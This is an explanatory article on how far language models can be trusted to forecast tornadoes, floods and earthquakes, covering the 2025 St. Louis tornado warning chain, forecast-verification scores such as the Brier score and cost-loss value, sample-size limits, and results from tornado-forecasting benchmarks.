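# Can frontier AI models be trusted to forecast tornadoes, floods and earthquakes?

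## Forecasts, warnings and the parts a language model can play

Most countries run public services that watch for natural hazards such as tornadoes, floods, tsunamis and earthquakes. In the United States, the National Weather Service covers storms and floods, and the Geological Survey covers earthquakes. Weather agencies run neural networks that predict the atmosphere from past weather data. Researchers have also begun to test language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as forecasters and as forecasters' assistants. Members of the public ask chatbots about storms whether or not anyone has tested them for that use. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose language models at a given date.

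A forecast is an estimate of how likely an event is in a given place and period. A warning is an official message telling people to act because a hazard is expected or under way. Different people produce the two, at different scales, and a warning can be bad even when the forecast behind it is good.

### One tornado, from the map to the sirens

Public records cover nearly every stage of the American forecasting and warning process for the tornado that hit St. Louis, Missouri, on the afternoon of May 16, 2025.

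Weather forecasting starts with measurements from radar, satellites, weather balloons and ground stations. These go into computer models that solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a grid too coarse to represent a tornado. According to *Identifying severe weather hazards further in the future with AI* (Snider, 2026), even the high-resolution models best suited to severe weather cannot simulate an individual tornado, only the larger storm that might produce one. Forecasters search the output for storm characteristics that tend to go with tornadoes and base their judgment on those.

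At the national scale, that judgement belongs to the Storm Prediction Center, a weather service office in Norman, Oklahoma. Its forecasters draw convective outlooks, which map the severe thunderstorm threat for today and the next seven days. The center's *SPC Convective Outlooks* defines each percentage on these maps as the chance of severe weather within 25 miles of a point, an area roughly the size of a large metropolitan area. Its older explainer, *SPC Probabilistic Outlook Information*, calls the percentages subjective probabilities because forecasters may consult guidance but choose the values themselves, rather than having a computer generate them.

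A 15% chance of a tornado is around seven times the normal risk even in the most tornado-prone parts of the country. The base rate there, meaning how often tornadoes happen in general without considering any forecast, peaks at slightly above 2% a day. The 15% applies to a circle of 25 miles' radius, which covers about 1,960 square miles. Late on the same day as the St. Louis tornado, another in southeast Kentucky cut a path 55 miles long and up to 1,700 yards wide. If a tornado that size crossed the whole circle at its full width, it would cover about 2.5% of it. A 15% outlook therefore leaves any one house with well under a 1% chance of a direct hit, which is why the Storm Prediction Center rules out accurate yes-or-no forecasts for a neighbourhood many hours ahead.

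National Weather Service staff covering western Kentucky began mentioning possible severe storms up to eight days before this outbreak, and the national outlooks highlighted their area five days before. At 12:20 pm on May 15, the Storm Prediction Center's *SPC May 15, 2025 1730 UTC Day 2 Convective Outlook* (2025) put a moderate risk, the fourth of five levels, over parts of southeast Missouri, southern Illinois and Indiana, and Kentucky. Its headline did not mention St. Louis, in east-central Missouri. By 2:31 pm the next day, the headline in the center's *SPC May 16, 2025 2000 UTC Day 1 Convective Outlook* (2025) covered the middle Mississippi and lower Ohio valleys.

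The same office issues tornado watches, which mean that conditions in a region favour tornadoes over the next several hours. One was already in force for eastern Missouri at 2:08 pm, when forecasters wrote the Storm Prediction Center's *Mesoscale Discussion 0817* (2025). They described many supercells (long-lived rotating thunderstorms) moving quickly into the area, and expected very large hail and occasional tornadoes.

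A warning, by contrast, is a local decision. A forecaster in a National Weather Service office watches the radar, decides that a particular storm is dangerous and outlines the places in its path. The St. Louis office issued the National Weather Service's *Tornado Warning* (2025) at 2:34 pm, covering the city and parts of three counties until 3:15. It cited rotation on radar because no one had yet confirmed a tornado. The National Weather Service puts the touchdown of the tornado, in which five people died, at about 2:41 in the suburb of Clayton, seven minutes after the warning. Its log also includes a report from the public of twisted power poles just west of Clayton at 2:37, so some people may have had less notice. In its *Severe Weather Statement* (2025), issued at 2:45, the National Weather Service reported a confirmed tornado over St. Louis and told people to take cover.

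Mike Smith Enterprises Blog's *Issues With the Forecasts and Warnings* (2025) argues that the warning could have come sooner, because an airport radar showed dangerous rotation at 2:29. Five more minutes would have nearly doubled the notice. It also says the warning gave the storm's direction as east when it was moving east-northeast, so some of the neighbourhoods named were the wrong ones. This is one critic's view, formed afterwards with more time to study the images than the forecaster on shift had.

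The last step was to sound the outdoor sirens, which the city controls, and they stayed silent. The City of St. Louis' *Mayor Cara Spencer Places CEMA Commissioner on Leave* (2025) explains why. The emergency management staff were at a workshop, away from the office that housed their activation button. When the warning came, their commissioner telephoned the fire department and gave an ambiguous instruction. Four days later, a test showed that the fire department's own button did not work. Better forecasting, by AI or any other means, would not have set off the sirens that afternoon. The city has since connected them to the weather service's warnings, so that they sound automatically.

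The Kentucky tornado, which killed 19 people according to the National Weather Service (2025), exposed a different weak point, the updating of a warning after it is issued. Balanced Weather's *Recapping the southeast Kentucky tornado*, by a former head of a local weather service office, credits the forecasters with warning in good time, at 10:29 pm Eastern. By 10:40 the radar was showing debris in the air, a clear sign of a tornado on the ground, but the public was not told of a confirmed tornado until 10:57, and the strongest wording came at 11:07. The former office head suspects that short staffing slowed the updates but cannot be certain, and a government spokesperson said the office was fully staffed throughout. The case for giving some of the writing to a language model is that someone has to keep rewriting the warning while also reading the radar.

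The records used to score forecasts are best estimates and can be revised. *NWS St. Louis Announces Changes To May 16, 2025 Tornado Damage Assessment* reports that, after a year's review and more than 10,000 additional damage points, the National Weather Service split the St. Louis track into two tornadoes and widened the main one to 1.8 miles.

### How far ahead each hazard can be foreseen

In everyday speech prediction and forecast mean the same thing. Seismologists separate them. A prediction commits to a time, a place and a magnitude within narrow limits, and it is either right or wrong. A forecast gives a probability. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of language-model forecasters, write the forecast of an event as

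P(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ,

where Z is 1 if the event happens, I_t is everything known at time t, and τ is the later date that settles the question. The forecaster may use nothing that became known after t.

Earthquake early warning starts after the rupture has begun, so it predicts only the shaking still to come farther away. In the notation above, the earthquake is already part of I_t. Sensors near the fault pick up the first waves, which are fast and mostly harmless, a computer estimates the earthquake's size and position, and an alert goes out ahead of the slower waves that do most of the damage. Those slower waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres a second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away. If detection and delivery take ten seconds, that town gets about 19 seconds of warning, while a town on top of the fault gets none.

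The notice people can hope for varies enormously by hazard:

- **Tornadoes.** Forecasters can often see days ahead that a region faces a dangerous day. For a particular town the notice is usually a matter of minutes.
- **River floods.** Days, and sometimes longer on a large river, because the water takes time to travel downstream and gauges measure it on the way.
- **Flash floods.** Forecasters can often flag the risk of extreme rain a day or more ahead. Which creek will rise may become clear only an hour or two before, or while the rain is falling.
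- **Earthquakes.** No one has demonstrated a reliable method of prediction. Seismologists forecast probabilities over years or decades for a region, and over days or weeks for aftershocks. Early warning adds seconds.

Whether AI can forecast disasters depends on the hazard as well as the system. Forecasting river levels well three days ahead would not show that a system could handle tornado warnings, where forecasters decide within minutes, still less that it could predict earthquakes, where nobody knows whether a usable signal exists before the rupture.

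### Weather models and language models

News reports tend to use "AI" for both specialised weather models and language models, which are quite different. A specialised AI weather model is a neural network trained on weather data to predict the atmosphere. It takes in numbers, such as temperature, wind and pressure, and produces numbers.

Snider describes two systems from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research that show how such networks fit into the chain. Since the spring of 2020, the center has published forecasts from a neural network that uses the storms in high-resolution physical models to compute the chance of tornadoes, hail or damaging wind over the next 48 hours. Some weather service forecasters now use it frequently. A newer, experimental system uses the output of AI weather models instead of physical models. It forecasts about a week ahead and runs in minutes, while a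 traditional model would need many hours. Its forecasts are less detailed, giving only the chance of some kind of severe weather without separating tornadoes from hail or wind. It still depends on traditional models for the data that train and check it.

A language model has learned mainly from text and works by continuing it. It may have absorbed a great deal of writing about meteorology, and it can accept a table of measurements or a radar image, but that doesn't mean it can turn them into a good probability. Xu and colleagues do not count purely numerical models as language-model forecasters, but use them as the standard to beat. In their reading, current evidence does not establish that language models extend a series of numbers more accurately than specialised forecasting models do. They cite one experiment in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy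 unchanged or improved it.

An AI weather model's good record is therefore no evidence that a chatbot can forecast well, even when the same company makes both. However, a language-model agent, which works in steps and calls tools and data sources before it answers, can use a specialised model and report the result. Most of the forecasting skill then comes from the tool, so evaluators need to test whether the agent picks the right tool, runs it correctly and reports its output accurately.

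### Four parts, and what trust means in each

A language model can take four parts in this chain.

A language model can make the forecast itself, using the evidence to estimate a probability, as the staff in Norman do. Deciding whether to trust its forecasts requires a long run of them, recorded before the outcomes, and a check on calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten).

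A language model can choose a physical model, set up the run, write the code and interpret the output. Its typical errors are careless ones, such as using a wrong date or confusing units. A run with such a mistake can still finish normally and produce a plausible answer, so the evidence on reliability here comes from experts who inspect the steps of each run.

A language model can write or translate warnings. It doesn't need forecasting skill for this, but it must accurately convey what the forecaster decided. The St. Louis dispute over "east" shows how much one word can matter. A test has to compare the place, time and instructions in each output with the original. For translations, people who speak the language have to make the comparison.

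A language model can also answer the public's questions. This role has the least supervision, because no forecaster reads the reply before the person acts on it. The most serious error is telling someone that there is no danger while an official alert is in force. A model that writes flawless warnings could still make this error by relying on an hour-old web page or by not asking where the person is. Evidence that a system can be trusted in this role has to come from asking it vague, hurried questions while alerts are in force.

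Ni, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN*, built a test that covers much of this chain, with 600 questions on American extreme weather from 2021. Their scoring supports treating the parts separately. They mark a choice of hazard type as right or wrong, a number by its relative error and a location by its distance from the true one, and they decline to give a single overall score for chained tasks. For most written answers, including public warnings, they count the share of essential points that the text contains. A warning that contained every essential point but added a false all-clear would still get full marks on that measure. They tried five existing weather agents and judged them far from ready for operational use.

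Good results on each step do not guarantee that the whole sequence will work. If each of four steps succeeds nine times in ten and the errors are independent, all four succeed about two times in three.

Trusting a model means relying on it for a stated use when evidence justifies doing so. The use must be specific enough to test, such as having a particular version of the model translate St. Louis tornado warnings into Spanish, with a bilingual forecaster approving each translation. The written argument that this use is safe enough is called an assurance case. Its conclusion has to be reassessed if the model version changes or the bilingual forecaster is no longer available.

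A language model must also be compared with the warning service people actually get. *Southwest severe weather outbreak raises concerns about NWS warnings* (Gerard, October 2026) describes a storm near San Mateo, New Mexico, that showed a clear debris signature on radar but had no warning. Gerard argues that such problems do not come specifically from the staffing and budget cuts of the previous two years. A language model that makes mistakes might still improve on a service that misses tornadoes, or it might add new mistakes to the old ones. We can find out only by testing it alongside the existing service.

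## How forecasts of rare events are scored, and what errors cost in theory

Evaluators need a score to compare a language model with an existing service. The most obvious score, the percentage of correct forecasts, is close to useless for rare events, as meteorologists found in 1884.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

That spring John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, ran an experiment in forecasting tornadoes for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States. Twice a day from March to May, he studied the surface weather map and labelled each district favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes, usually for the next eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results into one table.

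| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley was right on 2,708 of 2,803 occasions (96.6%), 28 with a tornado and 2,680 without. Two months after Finley published, the geologist G. K. Gilbert replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right on 2,752 occasions (98.2%).

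Yet Finley clearly had some skill, since tornadoes followed 28% of the tornado forecasts and under 1% of the others. The percentage correct hides this because most of it comes from the 2,680 occasions when a tornado was neither forecast nor observed, so meteorologists prefer measures that leave those out. The probability of detection is the share of tornado occasions that Finley forecast, 28/51 or 55%. The false alarm ratio is the share of tornado forecasts that no tornado followed, 72/100 or 72%. The critical success index accounts for both misses and false alarms by dividing the hits by the number of occasions when a tornado was forecast, observed or both, which gives 28/(28 + 72 + 23), or 23%. Someone who never forecasts a tornado scores zero on both the probability of detection and the critical success index.

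A forecaster who predicted tornadoes everywhere, every day, would detect all of them, but 98% of the forecasts would be false alarms, so neither the detection rate nor the false alarm ratio means much alone. The false alarm ratio is also easy to confuse with the false alarm *rate*, which divides the same 72 false alarms by the 2,752 occasions without a tornado and comes to 2.6%. A company could therefore advertise a 2.6% false alarm rate for the same forecasts that a critic faults for a 72% false alarm ratio.

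For modern tornado warnings the rate is not even available, because, as Glahn (2005) points out, nobody knows the number of correct negatives. (How many warnings did an office rightly not issue last Tuesday?) The critical success index (CSI) doesn't need that number. It follows from the probability of detection (POD) and the false alarm ratio (FAR):

1/CSI = 1/POD + 1/(1 − FAR) − 1

Gilbert, who invented the index, saw at once that it tends to be lower for rarer events, whatever the forecaster's ability. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives a made-up example of a year of daily rain forecasts with an index of 57%. That doesn't make the rain forecaster better than Finley, since rain is much easier to predict correctly by luck. Gilbert therefore subtracted the hits expected from luck alone, which for Finley's forecasts were 100 × 51/2,803, or about 1.8, and got a corrected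 score of 0.22. The philosopher C. S. Peirce instead subtracted the false alarm rate from the probability of detection and got 0.52. Both measures are still in use under the name "skill", so a reader can learn very little from a skill score without knowing its formula.

Scores also depend on what counts as a hit. When a critic named Curtis scored Finley's forecasts for June 1885, the critical success index came to 0.21. Counting tornadoes in neighbouring districts as hits raised it to 0.40. Anyone testing a language model on tornado maps must also decide whether to count nearby tornadoes, and should do so before seeing the results.

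### Scoring a probability

Finley also lost information by giving the same label to districts where conditions barely favoured tornadoes and districts where they strongly favoured them. Probabilities keep that difference, but a single probability is hard to mark right or wrong, so evaluators look at many together.

Besides calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happen one time in ten), evaluators look for resolution, the ability to sort occasions into groups with different outcomes. A forecaster who gives the base rate every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so the forecasts don't help someone decide whether to cancel school today.

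The Brier score measures both together. For N forecasts it is the average squared error,

Brier = (1/N) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

where p_i is the stated probability and y_i is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Its main attraction is that forecasters can't improve their expected score by shading the truth. Suppose the true chance is q and the forecaster states p. The expected score is

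q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and the rest is smallest when p equals q. Statisticians call such a score strictly proper, as *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains.

The same algebra, applied to groups of forecasts, separates calibration from resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the steps. Put all forecasts with the same stated probability p_k into one group. Let w_k be the group's share of all forecasts, q_k the frequency of the event within it, and ȳ the frequency overall. Then

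Brier = Σ w_k(p_k − q_k)² − Σ w_k(q_k − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first sum is the calibration error. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, so higher resolution gives a lower, better score. The remaining term, ȳ(1 − ȳ), depends only on how common the event is.

To see how these scores behave when events are rare, suppose tornadoes occur on 20 of 1,000 occasions, a base rate of 2%. A skilled forecaster can pick out 100 dangerous occasions that include 10 of those 20.

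| Stated probability | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% always | 0.0004 | 0 | 0.0200 |
| 2% always | 0 | 0 | 0.0196 |
| 10% on the dangerous 100, 1.1% otherwise | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0189 |
| 30% on the dangerous 100, 1.1% otherwise | 0.0040 | 0.0007 | 0.0229 |

A forecaster who always gives tornadoes a probability of zero gets a Brier score of 0.0200, which looks excellent on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 1. A low Brier score for a rare event is therefore not evidence of skill unless it is compared with the score for always forecasting the base rate. The usual comparison is the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the forecaster's score divided by the base-rate score. The well-calibrated forecaster in the table has a skill score of only 1 − 0.0189/0.0196, or about 4%, even though it singles out a tenth of the occasions that contains half of all the tornadoes.

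The forecaster who states 30% has found exactly the same dangerous occasions but still scores worse than the one who denies tornadoes altogether. If past forecasts show that "30%" has meant 10%, users can correct this fault by relabelling it. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* recommends this correction for unreliable probabilities. Relabelling cannot create resolution if the forecasts have none. It therefore matters a good deal whether an overconfident language model scores badly on reliability or on resolution, though the correction has to come from a record of the same model answering the same kind of question.

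The choice of base rate can also inflate a model's skill score. Suppose half the forecasts are for a region where tornadoes hit 4% of the time and half are for a region where they never do. A model that always forecasts 4% for the first region and 0% for the second gets a skill score of about 2% against the pooled rate of 2%, even though its forecasts ignore each day's weather. CAWCR warns that mixing unlike places or seasons can exaggerate skill in this way, so the fair comparison is with the local, seasonal base rate.

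### Errors in the tail

A Brier score for "will the river flood?" assesses the forecast at only one threshold, but people behind a levee also need to know how high the water might rise.

Two hypothetical models forecast the peak of a river that floods a town above 5 metres. Both give an 80% chance of a 4-metre peak. For the remaining 20%, the moderate model predicts 6 metres and the extreme model predicts 10. Both put the chance of flooding at 20%, so they get the same Brier score at the 5-metre threshold, 0.04 if the river stays below it and 0.64 if it rises above.

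The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this by covering every threshold. Let F(z) be the stated chance that the peak is z or lower, and y the peak that occurs. Then

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 when z is at or above y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score added up across all possible levels, and the result is in metres. If the river peaks at 4 metres, the moderate model is off by 0.2 from 4 to 6 metres, which gives 0.2² × 2 = 0.08. The extreme model is off by the same amount all the way up to 10 metres, which gives 0.2² × 6 = 0.24, three times as bad. If the river does reach 10 metres the order reverses. The moderate model gets 0.8² × 2 + 1² × 4 = 5.28 and the extreme model 0.8² × 6 = 3.84.

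*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found that more capable language models made larger upper-tail errors on some series that grow fast and sometimes collapse. It recommends that evaluations use the CRPS or another score that covers the tail, or else Brier scores at several high thresholds.

Even the CRPS penalises errors in small probabilities lightly, because it squares them. If a 10-metre flood has a true chance of 2% and a model gives it zero, the error adds 0.02², or 0.0004, to the expected penalty for each metre of the range affected. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, penalises such errors more heavily. If one model gives a flood a 2% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and the flood occurs, their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.96 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores are 3.9 and 6.9.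 A model that gave the flood zero probability would get an infinite logarithmic penalty. Whether such heavy penalties are appropriate depends on how the error affects the people using the forecast, which none of these formulas takes into account.

### What an error costs

The cost-loss model puts it in. Someone can pay C for protection, and will lose L if the event comes and they haven't paid. When the chance of the event is p, doing nothing costs pL on average, so protection is worth buying when C < pL, that is, when

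p > C/L

If protection costs C = 1 and an unprotected event causes a loss of L = 20, protection is worth buying when the chance of the event is above 5%. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance on 1,000 occasions, but the event happens on only 20 of them, or 2%. A user who trusts the model buys protection every time and spends 1,000. Doing nothing would have cost 20 × 20 = 400, so the forecasts leave the user 600 worse off. Both 10% and 2% mean the event is unlikely, but the error matters because they fall on opposite sides of the 5% threshold.

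The opposite mistake costs more. If the model gives a probability of 2% and the true probability is 10%, the user does nothing, expecting to lose 400 on average, but loses 2,000 on average, when full protection would have cost 1,000. *Evaluating Weather Forecasts from a Decision Maker's Perspective* (2025) bases its test of weather models on this kind of gap between the cost users expect from a forecast and the cost they incur.

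The model's overstatement leads only users with C/L between 2% and 10% to the wrong decision. A hospital with L = 200 has a threshold of 0.5% and should protect itself at either probability, while a shop with L = 5 has a threshold of 20% and should carry on as normal at either. The Brier penalty for stating 10% instead of 2% is (0.10 − 0.02)² = 0.0064, whatever the user's C/L. That is twice the average extra expense for users who all have L = 1 and whose costs are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

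According to Richardson, the Brier skill score equals the overall benefit to a population whose cost-loss ratios are spread evenly in this way, but real users' ratios don't seem to be. The few studies Richardson could find put the ratio at 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra fuel on aircraft and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. Users with such low ratios need forecasts that are accurate when probabilities are small. In Richardson's example from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which had a base rate of about 2%, had a Brier skill score of only 0.06 but gave users with the best-suited ratio around 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

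Finley comes out of this rather well. Give whoever is responsible for a district the same C = 1 and L = 20. Never protecting costs 51 × 20 = 1,020 over the three months, and always protecting costs 2,803. Protecting whenever Finley forecast a tornado costs 100 for the protection and 23 × 20 = 460 for the misses, 560 in all. Perfect forecasts would have cost 51. Richardson defines the value of a forecast as the saving it brings over the best fixed policy, divided by the saving from perfect forecasts:

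(1,020 − 560)/(1,020 − 51) = 0.47

Finley's forecasts were less accurate than always predicting no tornado, and 72% of his tornado predictions were false alarms, yet acting on them would have captured nearly half the possible saving. Only users with a cost-loss ratio between about 0.9% and 28% would have gained. Above that range it is cheaper to ignore the forecasts, and below it, it is cheaper to protect every day.

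### Where the rule breaks down

The rule p > C/L holds only if the stated probabilities are reliable. Its simplest form also assumes that spending C gives complete protection, that costs and losses (including deaths) can be measured in the same unit, and that the user cares only about the average result over many occasions.

Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If protection prevents only part of the loss, Richardson divides C by the preventable part, so a shelter that costs C = 1 and saves half of L = 20 has a threshold of 10% instead of 5%. People who dread a catastrophe more than its average cost implies should act at lower probabilities, and they can score outcomes by how bad they would be instead of by money.

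The assumption that one warning doesn't affect how people respond to the next is harder to drop. If a perfectly calibrated service warns whenever the probability reaches 5%, up to 95% of its warnings may be false alarms. In theory that is the right policy, but the calculation changes if people stop responding. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) adds a compliance rate, the chance that people act on a warning, which falls as false alarms increase. In the simplest version of the model, compliance equals the warning threshold and all forecast probabilities are equally common. The best threshold for a very cheap protective action then rises from nearly zero to about 58%.

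That figure comes from an assumed curve, not from observed behavior. Roulston and Smith find that raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5% when high probabilities are rarer and users are very intolerant of false alarms, conditions that are arguably closer to severe weather. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* includes both compounding losses and declining trust, and finds that the value of forecasts is highly sensitive to assumptions about compounding. How much people actually discount warnings after false alarms has to be measured.

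Roulston and Smith also conclude that forecasters who issue only a "yes" or "no" have already guessed the user's costs and patience with false alarms. If they issue honest probabilities, someone else can openly choose the threshold for acting. A chatbot that replies "you'll be fine" to a 4% tornado risk has chosen that threshold for a person whose circumstances it may have no information about. The right threshold is probably different for an able-bodied person with a basement than for someone who needs an hour to move a ventilator.

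### How many cases a claim needs

Calibration at low probabilities takes a lot of data to check. When an event has a true frequency p, the standard error of the frequency observed in n independent cases is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Evaluators need about 780 forecasts (0.02 × 0.98/0.005²) to estimate a frequency of 2% with a standard error of half a percentage point. Even then, the 95% range runs from roughly 1% to 3%, and the estimate is based on only about 16 events. All 780 must also be forecasts in which the model gave the probability being tested. If it gives 2% one time in ten, evaluators need about 7,800 forecasts in total.

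It takes far fewer cases to show that a model is badly wrong than to show that it is right. If a model keeps giving 10% and the event happens twice in 100 independent cases, luck is an unlikely explanation, because a true chance of 10% would produce two or fewer events only about one time in 500. Bradley, Schwartz and Hashino find in *Sampling Uncertainty and Confidence Intervals for the Brier Score* that assessing skill over the base rate for infrequent events takes a few hundred pairs of forecasts and outcomes.

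Safety claims often rest on failures that nobody has seen yet. Suppose testers put 300 questions to a chatbot while alerts are in force, and it never tells anyone that there is no danger. The formula above gives a standard error of zero, which is obviously wrong. The right question is how high the failure rate could be and still leave a reasonable chance of a clean record. Setting that chance at 5%,

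(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a test of n cases finds no failures, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n, using a 5% error level. (A University of York statistics note uses a stricter 2.5%, which gives about 3.7/n.) *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero. A chatbot that gives 300 answers without a false reassurance could still have a failure rate as high as 1%. If 100,000 people ask it about a storm, that could mean 1,000 false reassurances. To support a claim of fewer than one in 10,000, testers would need 30,000 answers without a failure, to questions that resemble what frightened people type.

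### Why one outbreak is not a thousand cases

This arithmetic assumes independent cases, but weather data are far from independent. A forecast map has thousands of points, and on the day of an outbreak most of the dangerous ones lie under the same weather system. If a model overestimates the moisture feeding the storms, it will be wrong in St. Louis and across the river in Illinois for the same reason. Counting those as two separate failures, or as two successes on a better day, overstates the evidence about the model's skill. If the system moves slowly, the next day's forecast may share the error.

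Statisticians have a rough correction for clustered data. If n forecasts fall into clusters of m, with a correlation of r between the outcomes inside a cluster, they are worth about

n/(1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Take 780 forecasts made for 20 places on each of 39 days, with an illustrative correlation of 0.3. They are worth about 116 independent cases, and the standard error on a 2% frequency grows from 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. The estimate can then barely tell 2% from 4%.

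*AgentCaster* (Chen, 2025) tests language models on tornado forecasts over 40 consecutive days in the spring of 2025. The benchmark contains 522 tornado reports, but 305 of them fell on just three days, so the sample size for judging how a model handles a major outbreak is closer to three than to 522.

Earthquakes cluster even more strongly, because they trigger aftershocks. Alim (2026), in *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts*, divided part of Central Asia into large squares and counted the earthquakes in each square every week. A neural network fitted the counts 3.4% better than a simple linear model, but the entire advantage came from one of the 4,420 weekly counts that Alim scored. Without that count, the network fitted 0.7% worse than the linear model.

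Clustering also undermines rankings. Under a proper score, honest probabilities earn the best score on average, but they may not give a developer the best chance of first place on a leaderboard. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows that when one hidden fact settles many questions together, a bold bet on that fact is more likely to win. On a test dominated by three outbreak days, a model that exaggerates every threat could finish first and then keep exaggerating through the quiet season that follows.

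Evaluators can get more realistic error bars by treating each outbreak as a single unit. For instance, they can recalculate the score many times with whole outbreaks drawn at random and measure how much it varies. The error bars will often be wide, and only more outbreaks can narrow them, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends testing over several separate periods. For tornadoes, that could take several spring seasons, and the developer will probably have replaced the model by then.

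## Tests of language models on tornadoes, floods and other severe weather

Tests of language models so far have been much shorter than several spring seasons. AgentCaster covers 40 days of tornado forecasting, SIREN-Bench contains 600 questions about American weather in 2021, and the main trial of a system called CHA-Flood replays past floods on one river in Oregon. The language model's responsibility also varies widely between tests. In AgentCaster it draws the forecast map itself, while in CHA-Flood a physical model computes the flood and the language model only helps choose the settings.

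Much of the other work on language models and weather doesn't measure forecasting skill. *A Modular LLM-Agent System for Transparent Multi-Parameter Weather Interpretation* (Sukhorukov, Zakharov and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on GPT-4o that turns tables of forecast data into illustrated reports, and leaves testing its accuracy to future work. In *AFDBench* (2026), Singh, Luitel and colleagues trained a small language model to write the technical discussions that National Weather Service offices publish, and raised its score for fidelity to the input data from 0.881 to 0.940. A discussion can score well on fidelity even if the forecast it summarizes is wrong. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) replays real alerts to test the advice that language models give the public.

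### AgentCaster: drawing the tornado map

Chen asked language models to make the same kind of tornado forecast as the Storm Prediction Center. For each day from March 1 to April 9, 2025, a model had to map the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point in the contiguous United States, using the same probability levels as the official maps, from 2% to 60%. Chen tested eight models in twelve configurations, including GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' training data ended before March 1, so they could not have memorised the outcomes.

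For each day, the language model worked from one run of the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh, a government weather model with a 3-kilometre grid. It could view any of 145 kinds of map at any of 25 hours, which made 3,625 images available per day. It could also retrieve up to 50 of 40,125 available soundings. A sounding charts temperature, moisture and wind from the ground upwards at one place, and forecasters use it to judge whether storms there could grow and rotate. After each image, the language model chose what to look at next. It then submitted the outlines of its risk areas as a list of coordinates.

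A tornado either happens or doesn't, so Chen needed a way to turn a day's reports into a map of percentages. The method, known as a practically perfect forecast, produces roughly the map that a forecaster might have drawn with advance knowledge of the reports. It replaces each tornado with a bell-shaped hill whose standard deviation is about 120 kilometres, adds up the hills, and works out how much of the total lies within 40 kilometres (25 miles) of each point. The result is an expected number of tornadoes, λ, which converts to a probability:

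P = 1 − e^(−λ)

An expected count of 0.36, for instance, gives 30%. The last step cuts the map into bands at the official thresholds.

The printed equations don't quite match the published results. Under the equations, a single isolated tornado gives an expected count of about 0.054 at its location, which should produce a 5% risk area there. Yet Chen's table of days lists three days with exactly one tornado as having no risk, so the program presumably scales the reports differently. This difference affects the scores because any risk area forecast on a "no risk" day counts as a false alarm. The Storm Prediction Center scored zero on March 5, 10 and 12, even though it forecast some tornado risk and at least one tornado occurred somewhere in the country on each of those days.

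On days with risk, Chen scores each band by dividing the area that the forecast and the true map share by the area that either of them covers. If a forecaster draws a 5% area of 100,000 square kilometres and half of it lies on a true 5% area of the same size, the score for that band is 50,000/150,000, or 33%. A forecaster who drew exactly the true 5% area but labelled it 10% would score zero for both bands. The day's score is the average over the bands. On days without risk, an empty map scores 100% and any other map scores 0%.

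| Forecaster | Overall score | Days with a valid map | Average error in position | Days when the highest risk was too high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Storm Prediction Center | 18.31% | 40 | 182 km | 40% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 8.51% | 39 | 358 km | 67% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 7.23% | 36 | 417 km | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.79% | 40 | 405 km | 68% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 6.28% | 31 | 398 km | 68% |
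| Grok 4 | 3.85% | 39 | 450 km | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.54% | 30 | 449 km | 83% |

The position error is the distance between the centres of the forecast and true risk areas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's error averaged 405 kilometres, nearly the distance from St. Louis to Chicago. The language models also overstated the risk. GPT-5 at its high setting marked tornado risk on every quiet day for which it produced a valid map.

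GPT-5 models scored lower with more reasoning, but this is weak evidence that reasoning does harm. Chen resampled the days to estimate the uncertainty and got overlapping ranges of 4.8% to 12.6% at the minimal reasoning setting and 1.3% to 7.8% at the high one. The days without valid maps also differed between settings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored almost the same with extended reasoning (6.64%) as without it. At every setting, GPT-5 requested fewer than one sounding a day on average, out of a permitted 50, so the extra reasoning went almost entirely into maps.

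### How far to trust the tornado score

A forecaster who submitted an empty map every day would have beaten all twelve configurations. The overall score weights each day by the highest risk on its true map, so a 30% day counts thirty times as much as a quiet one. The weights add up to 204, and blank maps on the 22 quiet days earn 22 of those points, or 10.8%. The best language model scored 8.51%. Gilbert's objection to Finley's percentages applies here too, even though the benchmark was designed to avoid the faults of simpler scores.

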